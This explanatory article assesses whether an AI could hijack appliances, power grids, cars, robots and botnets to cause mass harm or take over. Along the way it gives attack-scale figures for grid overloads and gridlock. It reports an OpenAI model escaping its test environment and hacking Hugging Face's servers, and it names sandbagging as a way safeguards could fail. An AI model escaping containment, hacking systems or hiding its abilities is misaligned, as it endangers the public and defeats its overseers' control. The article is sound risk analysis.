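# Could Networked Devices and Autonomous Weapons Turn on Humanity? The Skynet Picture Examined

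## The Skynet picture and the case against it

Skynet is a fictional military computer system, the enemy of humanity in the *Terminator* films that James Cameron began in 1984. Its name has become shorthand for an artificial intelligence (AI) that turns machines against their makers. The Skynet picture is the claim that an AI could seize networked machines, civilian and military, and use them to overpower humanity. Sceptics answer that real drones, robots and appliances are too weak, scattered, clumsy and dependent on human upkeep for this to work.

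The name Skynet returned to the news in 2026. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kellman and Bahr (2026), in *For some, so-called 'Skynet Day' came too close to sci-fi*, reported that 22 July had been nicknamed "Skynet Day", but added that the Skynet of the films "is not at hand". In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Franzen recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%.

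### What Skynet does in the films

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from 2029, recounts Skynet's history. Cyberdyne Systems built Skynet to run American strategic defence. The system was "hooked into everything, trusted to run it all". It became intelligent, judged all people a threat and started a nuclear war. Afterwards its machines hunted the survivors and forced some of them to work. When a human resistance finally broke its defences, Skynet sent a cyborg back to 1984 to kill the resistance leader's mother.

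*Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991) explains how the war starts. Cyberdyne has become the main supplier of military computers, and its equipment flies stealth bombers without crews. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997 and takes over strategic decisions from humans. On 29 August it becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to shut it down, and it fires on Russia to provoke a counterstrike on the United States. The resulting war kills three billion people.

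Popular retellings leave out some of these details. In these two films the government gives Skynet control of the missiles, so it never has to hack them. It spreads through the internet like a virus and takes over machines only in the third film, from 2003. Russia's retaliatory strike does much of the killing on Judgment Day. Skynet also needs slave labour, which means its machines cannot yet do everything.

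In the Skynet picture, an AI turns hostile, it gains control of machines, and the machines win. Each of these three claims can be true without the next. A hostile AI might never get out of its data centre, and one that got out and took over a million security cameras would still have no weapons. The first claim concerns motives and has its own large literature, known as AI alignment. Practical sceptics grant the hostility for the sake of argument and dispute the other two claims, which concern networks, weapons, fuel and spare parts.

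### Mass harm, takeover and extinction

A machine "win" could mean mass harm (many deaths or great damage), takeover (lasting control over humanity) or extinction (the death of everyone). Judgment Day is mass harm on an enormous scale, but Skynet eventually loses its war without causing extinction.

Nuclear war shows why extinction, mass harm and takeover need separate treatment. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, argued that wiping out the species would be harder than the cliché suggests. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* lists among the findings that nuclear war is an unlikely route to extinction and a pandemic a likelier one. If some people would survive even a full nuclear exchange, the argument holds against extinction. It does not hold against mass harm, because a war with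 survivors can still kill billions. It also leaves takeover unresolved, since the survivors might or might not govern themselves.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* considers what would happen if AI systems with the wrong goals took over, and concludes that a large fraction of people would die but that literal extinction seems unlikely. It adds that moderate disagreement about the death toll should probably not change what anyone does now. That may well be true for policy, but the distinction between takeover and extinction still matters when judging an argument, because a refutation of extinction is easy to mistake for a refutation of the whole danger.

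### The dispute over the comparison

Some critics reject AI takeover as a *Terminator* fantasy, and their best-known argument is that AI would have no motive to take over. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, September 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They wrote that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection favoured it, while AI systems never went through natural selection, so they lack that instinct and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They allowed that armies of superintelligent robots might one day fight a world war, but under human command.

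The columns of September 2026 are more varied. Steven Greenhut, in R Street Institute's *Terminators aren't coming for us yet, so chill over AI*, conceded that a report listing 1,664 incidents of AI systems slipping out of control that year reads like the film just before Skynet wakes up. He answered that every technology has good and bad sides and that legislators could not control this one anyway, which is an argument against regulation more than against the danger. Others explain the fear instead of answering it. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, holds that working in the industry makes people worse guides to its future. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) treats such stories as evidence about people more than about language models. Security researcher Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade,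 quoted in ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), calls the arguments "sci-fi" that helps the laboratories recruit. Even if all these claims are true, a fleet of drones could still be easy to hijack.

In the Australian Human Rights Institute's *How would AI actually kill all humans?*, Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imagined AI that turns the planet into paperclips. Walsh argues that the example confuses intelligence with power. Paperclip factories would need planning permission, he says, and objectors would go to court and activists would stand in front of the bulldozers. The argument has some merit, but these obstacles would slow an AI that works in the open and obeys the courts, and the AI in the Skynet picture does neither.

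Others think the danger is real but comes from people. Franzen expects that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, and that if it did attack, people would have other powerful AIs on their side. He worries instead about humans using AI to kill each other. TNW's *A beginner's guide to the AI apocalypse* (2020) argues that giant robot armies are implausible because killing people is too simple a task to need them. For the cost of one Terminator, a dictator could probably build thousands of tiny killer drones. This argument counts against the film's robots but offers little reassurance, since it implies that mass harm could be cheap.

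Many people who fear AI also dislike the comparison to Skynet. They fear a capable system pursuing a goal that people specified badly. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that the idea of robots that come to hate humanity and arrive with guns is ridiculous, and that such stories have damaged work on the risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI takeover, complained in 2018 that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article. His interviewer, the writer Sam Harris, called spontaneous malice "a cartoon fear".

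The pseudonymous blogger skluug (2022) includes both exchanges in *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post points out that Skynet attacks because it regards people as a threat, and in the sequel because they are trying to shut it down, rather than out of spontaneous hatred. This is close to instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and to remove whatever might stop it. That idea is also the usual reply to Zador and LeCun, since a machine can acquire such a reason from its task without having evolved an instinct. Skynet's motive is therefore closer to what researchers worry about than they tend to admit.

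The comparison is weaker on method, and skluug grants some of this. The time travel is absurd, and the war is a roughly fair fight in which the machines never do anything very clever, presumably because the plot needs a contest. The role of weapons is harder to determine than either camp suggests. The journalist Dylan Matthews wrote that an AI disaster would be "creepier" than the Terminator, drawing on a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence. Matthews took influence to mean persuasion, but Christiano replied that he had meant power in general, with control of the military as a central example.

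Soldiers use the comparison too. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", in which machines might make and carry out life-or-death decisions before people had agreed on the rules. Kellman and Bahr also quote Cameron, who said in 2023 that the weaponisation of AI was the biggest danger.

### Munroe's robot apocalypse

Randall Munroe, the cartoonist behind the web comic xkcd, made the practical objection vividly in 2012, when a reader asked him how long humanity would last in a robot apocalypse. He had worked on robots at NASA, where he learned that they "never, ever work right". In *Robot Apocalypse*, he therefore considered only how far the machines that already exist would get if all of them turned on us and attacked blindly.

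In Munroe's scenario, most laboratory robots would fall over on their way to the door, and the few that got through wouldn't get far. Phones could run up credit card bills and make piercing noises, but they could do little physical harm. Most cars are parked, and few can tell where they are going without a driver, so they would hit trees and telephone poles. The roughly ten million cars moving on American roads at any moment would endanger the people inside them, and Munroe expects "a heavy toll, but not a decisive one". Factory robots are the biggest robots, but they are bolted to the floor and would be harmless once everyone had left the room.

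Robots built to fight would do little better. A person could escape a hobbyist's battle robot by sitting on the kitchen counter, and destroy it by letting the sink overflow. Bomb-disposal and riot-control robots are few and mostly in storage, and a couple of firefighters could subdue a stray armed prototype. Munroe takes military drones more seriously, calling them "pretty dangerous", but they would soon run out of fuel and missiles, and many would be stuck in hangars when the revolution began.

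He makes an exception for nuclear weapons. People have to turn the keys, he notes, but computers carry the messages to those people and could send false ones. He finds some hope in the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, which destroys electronics. Machines that wanted to replace humanity would have to survive their own attack, and a few human strikes in the upper atmosphere might destroy any that did.

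The essay is humorous but makes a serious argument, which depends on two suppositions. The first, that the machines act "blindly", rules out planning, so no machine waits for a better moment or works with another. The second, that there is no new technology, limits the scenario to the machines of 2012. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why You Should Stop Worrying About the Robot Apocalypse*, which retold the essay, also cited a website's half-joking prediction that the robots of the day were forerunners of machines more agile than any athlete. Munroe did not dispute this and said himself that the technology was constantly improving. His results are also less reassuring than his jokes suggest. The cars alone cause mass harm, and in the one case where he fears for civilisation, the machines succeed by deceiving people.

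### The sceptic's argument in seven premises

Put together from Munroe and later writers, the full case against the Skynet picture runs as follows.

1. Hijacked devices can do little damage. A connected device is a consumer or industrial machine that takes instructions or software over a network, such as a thermostat, a car or a robot vacuum. Most of them cannot hurt anyone who steps away.
2. No controller could direct them together for long. Criminals do assemble botnets, large sets of hijacked devices that obey one controller. A maker can also send a remote update, meaning new software that goes over the network to every device of a kind. But devices differ, and their owners can unplug them.
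3. Armed machines depend on human crews. People fuel, load, launch and repair them. This holds, the sceptic says, even for an autonomous weapon, which once activated selects and attacks targets without further human action.
4. Robots lack dexterity, the ability to handle varied objects with the right force and to recover from slips. A humanoid robot has roughly human arms, legs and reach and is meant for many tasks, but the shape of a hand does not supply the skill.
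5. Machines run down without people. They need electricity, parts and chips, and people keep all three coming. An AI that killed everyone would soon stop working unless it was already what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI: AI systems and their machines that could maintain and multiply themselves if every human died.
6. An AI would have to work through devices. It could not get the same results by paying, persuading or deceiving people.
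7. These limits will not lift unseen or faster than safeguards. Progress in robotics and AI will show up in tests and products early enough for people to respond. Sandbagging, deliberately performing below one's ability in a test, would be one way for this to fail.

The first five premises describe separate obstacles, and an AI would have to overcome enough of them at once to take over. If cars turn out to be deadlier than Munroe thought, someone would still have to coordinate them and keep them running, so the case against takeover can survive the loss of one premise. Losing one premise can defeat the case against mass harm, because a fleet of armed drones could kill thousands of people before its batteries ran out.

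The last two premises determine how much the first five prove. If an AI can hire or trick people into doing what its machines cannot, the weakness of robot vacuums shows little about what the AI could do. If the machines' limits can disappear quickly or unnoticed, the first five premises are true only for now. Munroe's essay supports the sceptic on damage, crews, dexterity and upkeep, but not on coordination, since he assumes that every machine rebels at once. His example of lying computers also counts against the premise that an AI must work through devices alone. At the start, he set aside the question of whether the limits would last.

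## What hijacked appliances and vehicles could do

The harm a hijacked device can do depends mainly on how much force or heat it can produce. A doorbell camera produces almost none, a water heater can put out five kilowatts of heat, and a family car weighs a tonne and a half and can travel at motorway speed. The sceptic's first premise, that hijacked devices can do little damage, is therefore strongest for cameras and weakest for cars. Millions of appliances that are harmless individually also pose a less obvious danger together, because they draw on the same electricity grid.

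### Direct harm in the home

Cameras, speakers, televisions and phones only sense or display things, so someone who hijacked them could spy on people, keep them awake or feed them false information, but could hardly injure them. The worst direct harm is probably a seizure, set off by a flashing screen in a person with photosensitive epilepsy. Medical devices are more dangerous, since a wrong dose from an insulin pump can kill, though only the person wearing it.

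Appliances that heat or cool use a lot of power. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018), a study of attacks on the electricity grid, lists an air conditioner at about 1,000 watts, a space heater at 1,500, an electric oven at 4,000 and a water heater at 5,000. The worst these appliances can do directly is burn someone or start a fire. Much of the protection against this comes from physical parts that don't take instructions over a network. A fuse or circuit breaker cuts the current when a circuit draws too much. A thermal cut-out, often a strip of two metals that bends as it warms, opens the circuit at a fixed temperature. A water heater also has a valve that releases excess pressure.

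Safeguards such as fuses don't remove the danger entirely, because a space heater can set fire to a curtain while drawing its normal current. The chance in any one home is small, but a hijacker might reach many homes. Suppose ten million ovens and heaters came on at once and one in 10,000 started a fire. That would cause 1,000 fires, about as many as American homes have on an ordinary day. At one in 1,000, it would cause ten days' worth of fires within an hour or so, and fire brigades would struggle. The true rate is unknown. Switching off heating in a cold spell or cooling in a heatwave could also kill frail people who live alone, because they may not notice the failure in time.

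Most household machines that move are weak. A robot vacuum runs on a few tens of watts, less than an old-fashioned light bulb. A smart lock's motor is just strong enough to slide a bolt, and a person inside can usually turn the lock by hand. Robot lawnmowers have blades, but they are slow and stay on the lawn. Larger machines outside the home deserve more caution. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) point out in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that a large civilian drone could do damage by crashing into a crowd. Humanoid robots are also stronger than vacuums, but the harm they could do depends on their dexterity.

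### Overloading the electricity grid

A power grid has to match supply to demand from moment to moment. When demand jumps, the turbines slow down and the frequency of the current falls below normal, which is 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. Generators respond automatically by producing more. If the frequency still falls too far, protective relays disconnect the generators to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a transmission line. When that line disconnects, its power shifts to other lines, which may overload in turn, a process engineers call cascading failure.

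Soltan, Mittal and Poor of Princeton University asked whether a botnet of high-wattage appliances could trigger such failures by switching on or off together. They had no large real grid on which to test frequency, so they used a standard nine-node toy model of the western North American grid. To test cascades, they used detailed data on the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008.

A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American regional grid with more than 5,000 nodes, and added the grid's protective equipment. The table counts every appliance as a one-kilowatt air conditioner.

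| Study | Grid | Sudden change in demand | Appliances needed | Simulated result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Nine-node model | +30% | about 90,000 | Every generator disconnects within ten seconds |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +1% | about 180,000 | One line fails, nobody loses power |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | +10% | about 1.8 million | 11 lines fail, 46% of demand loses power |
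| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 | +1% | about 210,000 | 263 lines fail, 86% of demand loses power |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +1% | about 822,000 | No protection activates |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +10% | over 8 million | The grid cuts off 5% of demand and stays up |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | +30% | about 24 million | The grid splits into islands, without a total blackout |
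| Huang and colleagues | North American region | −30% | about 24 million | A quarter of generation disconnects, then the frequency recovers |

The main reason for the difference is load shedding. When the frequency falls below a set threshold, a real grid automatically cuts off blocks of customers, sparing sites such as hospitals, so that the remaining demand matches supply before the generators disconnect. Huang and colleagues raised demand by 15% on the nine-node model. All the generators disconnected without load shedding, but with it the grid dropped 15% of its load in two steps, the frequency recovered and no line stayed overloaded.

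The two teams also treated overloaded lines differently. In the Princeton simulation, a line failed as soon as it carried more than its rated power. A real line heats up and sags first, and its relay trips after a delay that depends on the size of the overload. Operators can often fix the problem before the relay trips.

Huang and colleagues were surprised that a 1% rise in demand could bring down most of Poland's grid. Operators have to run a grid so that it survives the loss of any one component, including its biggest power station. Texas, for example, holds at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve against the loss of nuclear units, while 1% of its peak demand is about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues concluded that the Polish grid in the model did not meet this standard. Soltan and colleagues had warned that they had not fully modelled load shedding and that their cascades might be a worst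 case. They added that air conditioners take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which would make a sudden rise in demand more gradual.

For a well-run grid, the later study is the better guide because it covers a far larger system and includes the equipment built to stop such failures. Even an attacker who controlled 20% of demand and swung it sharply up then down did not immediately disconnect any generators. Repeated attacks could use up the load a grid can shed, but each round would also cut off some of the attacker's own appliances. But Huang and colleagues assumed that every relay works as intended, and some real blackouts have started with one that didn't. They also assumed that the hijacked appliances were spread evenly across the grid.

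An attacker would also need to control many high-wattage appliances in one region, which is a further obstacle. Mirai, the botnet that the Princeton team used for comparison, had about 600,000 devices, but they were spread around the world and were mostly cameras, video recorders and routers, which draw very little power. High-wattage appliances that can be controlled remotely do exist in large numbers, however. The Princeton team estimated that smart thermostats in North American homes could already control 35 gigawatts in 2018, if each ran two air conditioners.

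### Weak spots and solar panels

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) dropped the assumption that an attack would be spread evenly across the grid. Cardenas had also worked on the reassuring 2019 study, and the new simulations confirmed that protective systems usually absorb an evenly spread attack. But 150,000 devices of three kilowatts each, about 7% of demand, could black out a simulated New England grid in roughly ten seconds if they acted where the grid was weakest at the time. Distant generators could not get enough power to the affected area, and ordinary load shedding did not help much because it cut demand everywhere, not just in the area that was short of power.

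This result weakens the 2019 conclusion but does not restore the 2018 one. The New England model has only 39 nodes, and the attacker needs accurate, current information about the grid. Errors of 5% in that information made the best attack about a quarter less effective. In the team's simulations, the attacks also succeeded far less often when the grid shed load first where the voltage was falling fastest.

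A very large grid takes more power to disturb. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate for continental Europe, where the first protective power cuts (load shedding) start when the frequency falls to 49 hertz. To pull it down that far, an attacker would have to control 2 to 3.5 times the power in the grid's fastest reserve. That reserve is about 3,000 megawatts, so the attack would take six to ten million one-kilowatt appliances.

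Heat pumps and car chargers make grids easier to disturb because they add large loads that someone can control over the internet. Solar panels and wind turbines do too, because they replace heavy spinning generators, whose momentum (inertia) slows any change in frequency. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) reports that earlier research found the worst effects where demand is concentrated. The study uses a model of the British grid and tests fast-responding batteries as a defence. In *Protecting the Grid Against MAD Attacks*, the Princeton team worked out how to run generators so that a sudden jump in demand does not immediately overload any line. Route Fifty (2019) reported that this might raise costs by about 6% and would let a test grid withstand a 9% jump in demand.

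Solar equipment may be a more serious weakness than air conditioners. An inverter converts a solar panel's output into the alternating current that the grid uses, and many inverters can be reached over the internet. *Grid Trouble in Paradise* (Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues, 2026) found 66,379 exposed solar devices in more than 150 countries, at least 11,826 of them running software with known flaws. An air conditioner can only draw more or less power, but an inverter can also change the flow of reactive power, which moves back and forth between generators and equipment and helps hold up the voltage. An attacker therefore needs far fewer inverters than appliances.

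Raymaker and colleagues used a model of the power grid on Oahu, Hawaii's most populous island, to test what the exposed devices could do. They checked by hand which exposed inverters an attacker could use. These totaled 41.1 megawatts, on a grid with a peak demand of 1,100 megawatts. In the worst cases, the voltage at 18 of the grid's 37 nodes fell below 80% of normal, low enough to damage motors and cause outages. Six of the 89 lines were overloaded by up to 12%.

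Those figures are upper limits. The researchers computed the worst case separately for each node and line, so a single attack would not produce all these results. They also assumed full control of every exposed inverter, and low-voltage violations first appeared when the attacker controlled 40% of the capacity. But the exposed inverters are real, and in December 2025 attackers targeted similar equipment, disrupting renewable energy sites across Poland through control interfaces exposed to the internet. A later analysis, cited by Raymaker and colleagues, estimated that a broader attack could have removed more than a gigawatt of generation at once.

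A long blackout kills people. After a winter storm cut power to millions of Texans in February 2021, state health officials counted 246 deaths, many of them from cold. Restarting a large grid after a total blackout takes days, and Soltan and colleagues found that a grid is especially easy to bring down while it is restarting. An attacker who kept control of enough appliances might therefore prolong a blackout. But the blackout would also switch off most of those appliances, along with the home routers through which they receive commands.

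### Cars on the road

Hijacked cars could be dangerous even without a power grid. Munroe estimated how many cars are moving in the United States at any moment by dividing the miles Americans drive in a year by an average speed of 30 miles an hour, and then by the number of hours in a year. His figure of three trillion miles gives 11.4 million cars, which he rounded down to ten million. Americans now drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, which raises the average to about 12.5 million vehicles. Rush hour might double that number. The country has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so over 95% of them are standing still at an average moment.

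A hijacker could not reach all of those 12.5 million, since many older cars have no internet connection. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) puts the number of connected vehicles in the United States at more than 40 million, and nearly every new car since then has been connected. In 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek demonstrated the danger to drivers by remotely disabling a Jeep on a highway with a journalist at the wheel.

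Munroe's drivers could fight back because the steering wheel was mechanically linked to the wheels and they could pull the parking brake. Both defences are weaker in many newer cars, where a motor can turn the steering by itself to keep the car in its lane, and the parking brake is an electronic switch.

Suppose a hijacker reached a tenth of the moving vehicles, with an average of 1.5 people in each, and one in a hundred of those people died. By a rough calculation, the attack would kill almost 19,000 people within minutes, nearly half the number now killed on American roads in a year. The one-in-a-hundred rate is a guess, but a lower rate would still be a disaster. The attack would work properly only once, because survivors would get out of their cars and stay out, and a car without a driver would be blind, as Munroe described.

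### How many stalled cars would block a city

Hijacked cars could also do harm by stopping. Vivek and colleagues, a group of physicists, simulated traffic in which some cars halt at random and the rest try to drive around them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of their simulations on a three-lane road. Congestion mattered less than the position of the stalled cars, which close a road as soon as they happen to stand side by side, or nearly so, across all its lanes.

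The arithmetic is simple for a one-kilometre road with two lanes. Two stalled cars in neighbouring lanes block the way if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, because no other car can then weave between them. For any one pair, the chance of this is about 2.8%. With six stalled cars in each lane there are 36 such pairs, and the chance that none of them blocks the road is 0.972 multiplied by itself 36 times, or about 36%. The road is therefore blocked with a probability of roughly 64%, although the stalled cars make up less than 5% of bumper-to-bumper traffic. The team's general formula covers any number of lanes (ℓ), where L is the length of the road, s is the 14-metre gap and ρ is the number of stalled cars per kilometre of lane:

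P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(ℓ−1) × (2 − s/L)^(ℓ−1)]^((L × ρ)^ℓ)

The team then applied the formula to every street in Manhattan. At about 13 stalled cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into separate pieces. That is about 10% of the cars the streets can hold, or 30% of those present in moderate traffic. Above 20 per kilometre, almost every road was blocked. Access to hospitals and fire stations fell steeply once the network broke up. The network stayed connected with fewer than about 2,500 stalled cars on the whole island, though in one run 2,500 cars closed more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

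Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each accounted for about a tenth of the vehicles registered in New York State. If every car from one of these makers stopped at rush hour, there would be a more than 40% chance that the city would be split into parts cut off from each other by road. If every car from two of them stopped, the chance would be over 95%. The same calculation suggests that dividing the city's cars among 20 separate networks would help protect it, because a hacker who broke into one network would have less than a 10% chance of causing city-wide gridlock.

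The model describes the first moments after the cars stop, before anyone tows them away or pushes them onto the pavement. The study does not estimate deaths. Gridlock alone would probably kill relatively few people, mainly those who needed an ambulance or a fire engine. It would be much more dangerous during a blackout or a wave of fires.

### What driverless fleets change

Driverless cars remove two of the limits in Munroe's scenario, because they can find their way and nobody sits at the wheel to resist. They can also set off by themselves when parked, which ordinary cars can't usefully do. The cars in a fleet share software, so one flaw could affect all of them. Vivek and colleagues assumed that cars stop at random, but a hijacker who could choose where driverless cars stopped would presumably need fewer cars.

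Driverless fleets have already caused traffic jams without being hijacked. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and held up other traffic until the company suspended its service. Waymo, the largest American operator, had only a few thousand cars across several cities at the time. That is too few to break up the road network of a place like Manhattan if they stopped at random, but fleets are growing.

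Vermeer and colleagues describe what could happen if fleets became large and a highly capable AI, or a state using one, took control of them. Vermeer, the lead author, is the same RAND scientist who doubts that AI could easily cause extinction. Hijackers could make cars collide or use larger vehicles to carry explosives. In the most elaborate scenario, robots, vehicles and drones attack the oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach while other vehicles block the roads to emergency services. About a million people live or work nearby, and the ports handle a third of America's container shipping. The scenario assumes far more capable robots than anyone has deployed, and somebody would have to obtain and load the explosives.

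### Mass harm and takeover

Hijacked devices could cause mass harm without any new technology, though the sceptic is right that most connected devices pose little danger individually. A person can walk away from nearly everything in a modern home, and fuses and cut-outs restrain much of the rest. But cars already move fast enough to kill thousands of people if enough of them were hijacked at once, and an attack on a badly protected grid could leave millions without power in winter.

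Hijacked appliances and vehicles could not take over a society and govern the people who survived the attack. Crashes and blackouts do most of their damage early, and they use up the means of attack, because the cars are wrecked, the appliances lose power, and people stop trusting whatever still works. A stalled car cannot guard a building or make anyone obey an order. Hijacked devices could still weaken a society that was facing some other threat, and that might matter a great deal.

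## Commanding many devices at once, and switching them off

Hijacked cars or heaters can do serious harm only if many of them act together. The sceptic's second premise is that no controller could coordinate them for long, because devices differ and their owners can unplug them. How well this premise holds depends on the task, since switching on a million heaters at six o'clock takes far less coordination than fighting a war with them.

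### From broadcast to live adjustment

In a broadcast, an attacker sends the same command to every device. This requires access to each device, or to a server that controls them all, but very little communication or computing. Sending a 100-byte command to ten million devices takes one gigabyte of data in total, less than a film download, and no device has to reply.

Assigning different roles in advance takes more knowledge. Suppose some cars are to block the roads around fire stations while heaters in the same district overload the grid. The attacker has to find out what each device is, where it is and whether it is on, and then work out a plan. The attacker can spend weeks on this, and a device with a clock and stored orders needs no connection when the attack starts. But the plan goes out of date as cars move, and it doesn't change when the police start towing them away.

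An army's machines have to keep responding to what their opponents do. Each device has to report what it senses, and the controller has to interpret the reports and send new orders before the situation changes. A modest video stream uses about two megabits per second, so a million cameras would send the controller about two terabits per second. More advanced machines could interpret their own surroundings and report less, but a doorbell or a thermostat has far too little computing power to do this. Radio links also drop out, and opponents can jam them.

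The variety of devices makes it hard to command many at once. A household might own a thermostat, a car and a vacuum from three makers, each with its own software, accounts and servers, and code written for one will usually not run on another. An attacker can guess passwords device by device, exploit a flaw that all devices of one model share, or take over the server through which a maker controls its products. Taking over a server is usually the hardest, but it can give the attacker control of a whole fleet of devices at once.

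### What botnets have done

Criminals have been broadcasting commands to large numbers of devices for a decade. The Mirai malware, which appeared in 2016, got into devices by trying a short list of factory-set passwords that many owners had never changed. Its operators used it mainly for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which many devices send traffic to one target until it stops responding. In October 2016, one such attack on Dyn, a company that helped browsers find websites, made Twitter, Netflix and many other sites unreachable for hours in parts of the United States and Europe.

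Newer botnets reach devices that Mirai could not. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that the Kimwolf botnet infected millions of Android TV boxes almost overnight. It spread through flaws in residential proxy services, which rent out people's home internet connections to customers who want to hide their location. Those flaws let it into home networks, where devices are normally shielded from the internet. According to Google's *We’re taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025), the devices in that botnet came with malicious software already installed, so the criminals behind it did not have to break in.

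Investigators count devices in different ways, so the figures below give only a rough sense of scale. The Hacker News' *Kimwolf Botnet Hijacks 1.8 Million* (2025) reported the count for Kimwolf alone. The March 2026 figure covers Kimwolf and three other botnets that American, Canadian and German authorities disrupted together, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets* (2026). The highest count comes from the security company Qrator Labs, as reported in TechRadar's *Hackers can now launch massive 2Tbps attacks* (2026).

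| Botnet | Date of count | Devices | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai | 2016 | about 600,000 | DDoS attacks |
| BadBox 2.0 | July 2025 | over 10 million | Advertising fraud |
| Kimwolf | December 2025 | 1.8 million | DDoS attacks, proxies |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | March 2026 | over 3 million | DDoS attacks, extortion |
| Largest botnet tracked by Qrator Labs | Early 2026 | 13.5 million | DDoS attacks |
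| XCPE | November 2026 | over 1.3 million | Proxies, advertising fraud |

Attacks like these require little from each device. The largest the Justice Department describes reached about 30 terabits per second. Spread over all three million devices, that would be 10 megabits per second each, an upload speed many home connections can reach. The commands are simple too, because every device can attack the same target in the same way.

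Some victims lost tens of thousands of dollars, but the hijacked devices were mostly TV boxes, cameras and routers, which cannot hurt anyone directly. Botnets are therefore good evidence of how many devices one controller can reach, but not of how much physical harm could follow.

### One maker as a single point of control

A remote update can reach devices faster than a botnet usually spreads. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its protective software. The computers accepted its updates automatically, so nobody had to break into them. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it crashed 8.5 million computers. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations.

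An attacker would first have to gain control of such a channel. Many makers sign their updates digitally, and devices check the signature before they install anything. This protection can fail. In 2020 Russian intelligence hid a back door in a genuine, signed update from SolarWinds, which makes software for managing networks, and up to 18,000 customers installed it. But crashing a computer is much easier than making it do something complicated, so CrowdStrike's accident shows more about how many machines an update can reach than about how much control it gives. Makers can also release updates in stages, which lets them stop a bad one early.

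Sometimes a device's manufacturer builds the botnet. Krebs on Security reports that Google blamed the XCPE botnet on Videostrong, a Chinese maker of TV boxes, which had put malicious software on its own products and sold criminals access to them. Videostrong got round Google's required security tests by loading the software just after the owner first switched the box on. Google and its partners dismantled the botnet in November 2026. They probably also cut criminals off from more than ten million other devices, including karaoke machines and healthcare equipment.

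Makers of household robots have left similar weaknesses. Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, describes how Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum exchanged data with DJI's servers. The servers then gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, including their cameras and microphones. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

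A flaw in one maker's products does not usually give an attacker access to another's. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* mentions a South Korean test of six vacuum brands, in which Samsung and LG did well and three Chinese models had serious flaws. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of four-legged robots, also found that security varied greatly between makers, but that flaws in robots from the Chinese company Unitree affected its entire fleet. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) described one such flaw, which gave an attacker complete control of two four-legged and two humanoid models over a short-range wireless link. An infected robot could then infect others nearby without human help. Because the link is short-range, the infection might spread quickly through a warehouse full of robots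 but would hardly spread between homes a kilometre apart.

The variety of devices therefore protects well against an attacker who wants to control everything, but less well against one who wants a single large fleet. One fleet could be enough for mass harm, since in the Manhattan traffic model, stopping one big maker's cars had a fair chance of splitting up the city's road network. An attacker who wanted to command many fleets would have to break into many companies, which would be a lot of work for a human gang. AI systems could do it faster if they could divide the tasks among themselves.

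### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what some of them did. METR evaluates AI systems, and Ajeya Cotra was one of the three investigators.

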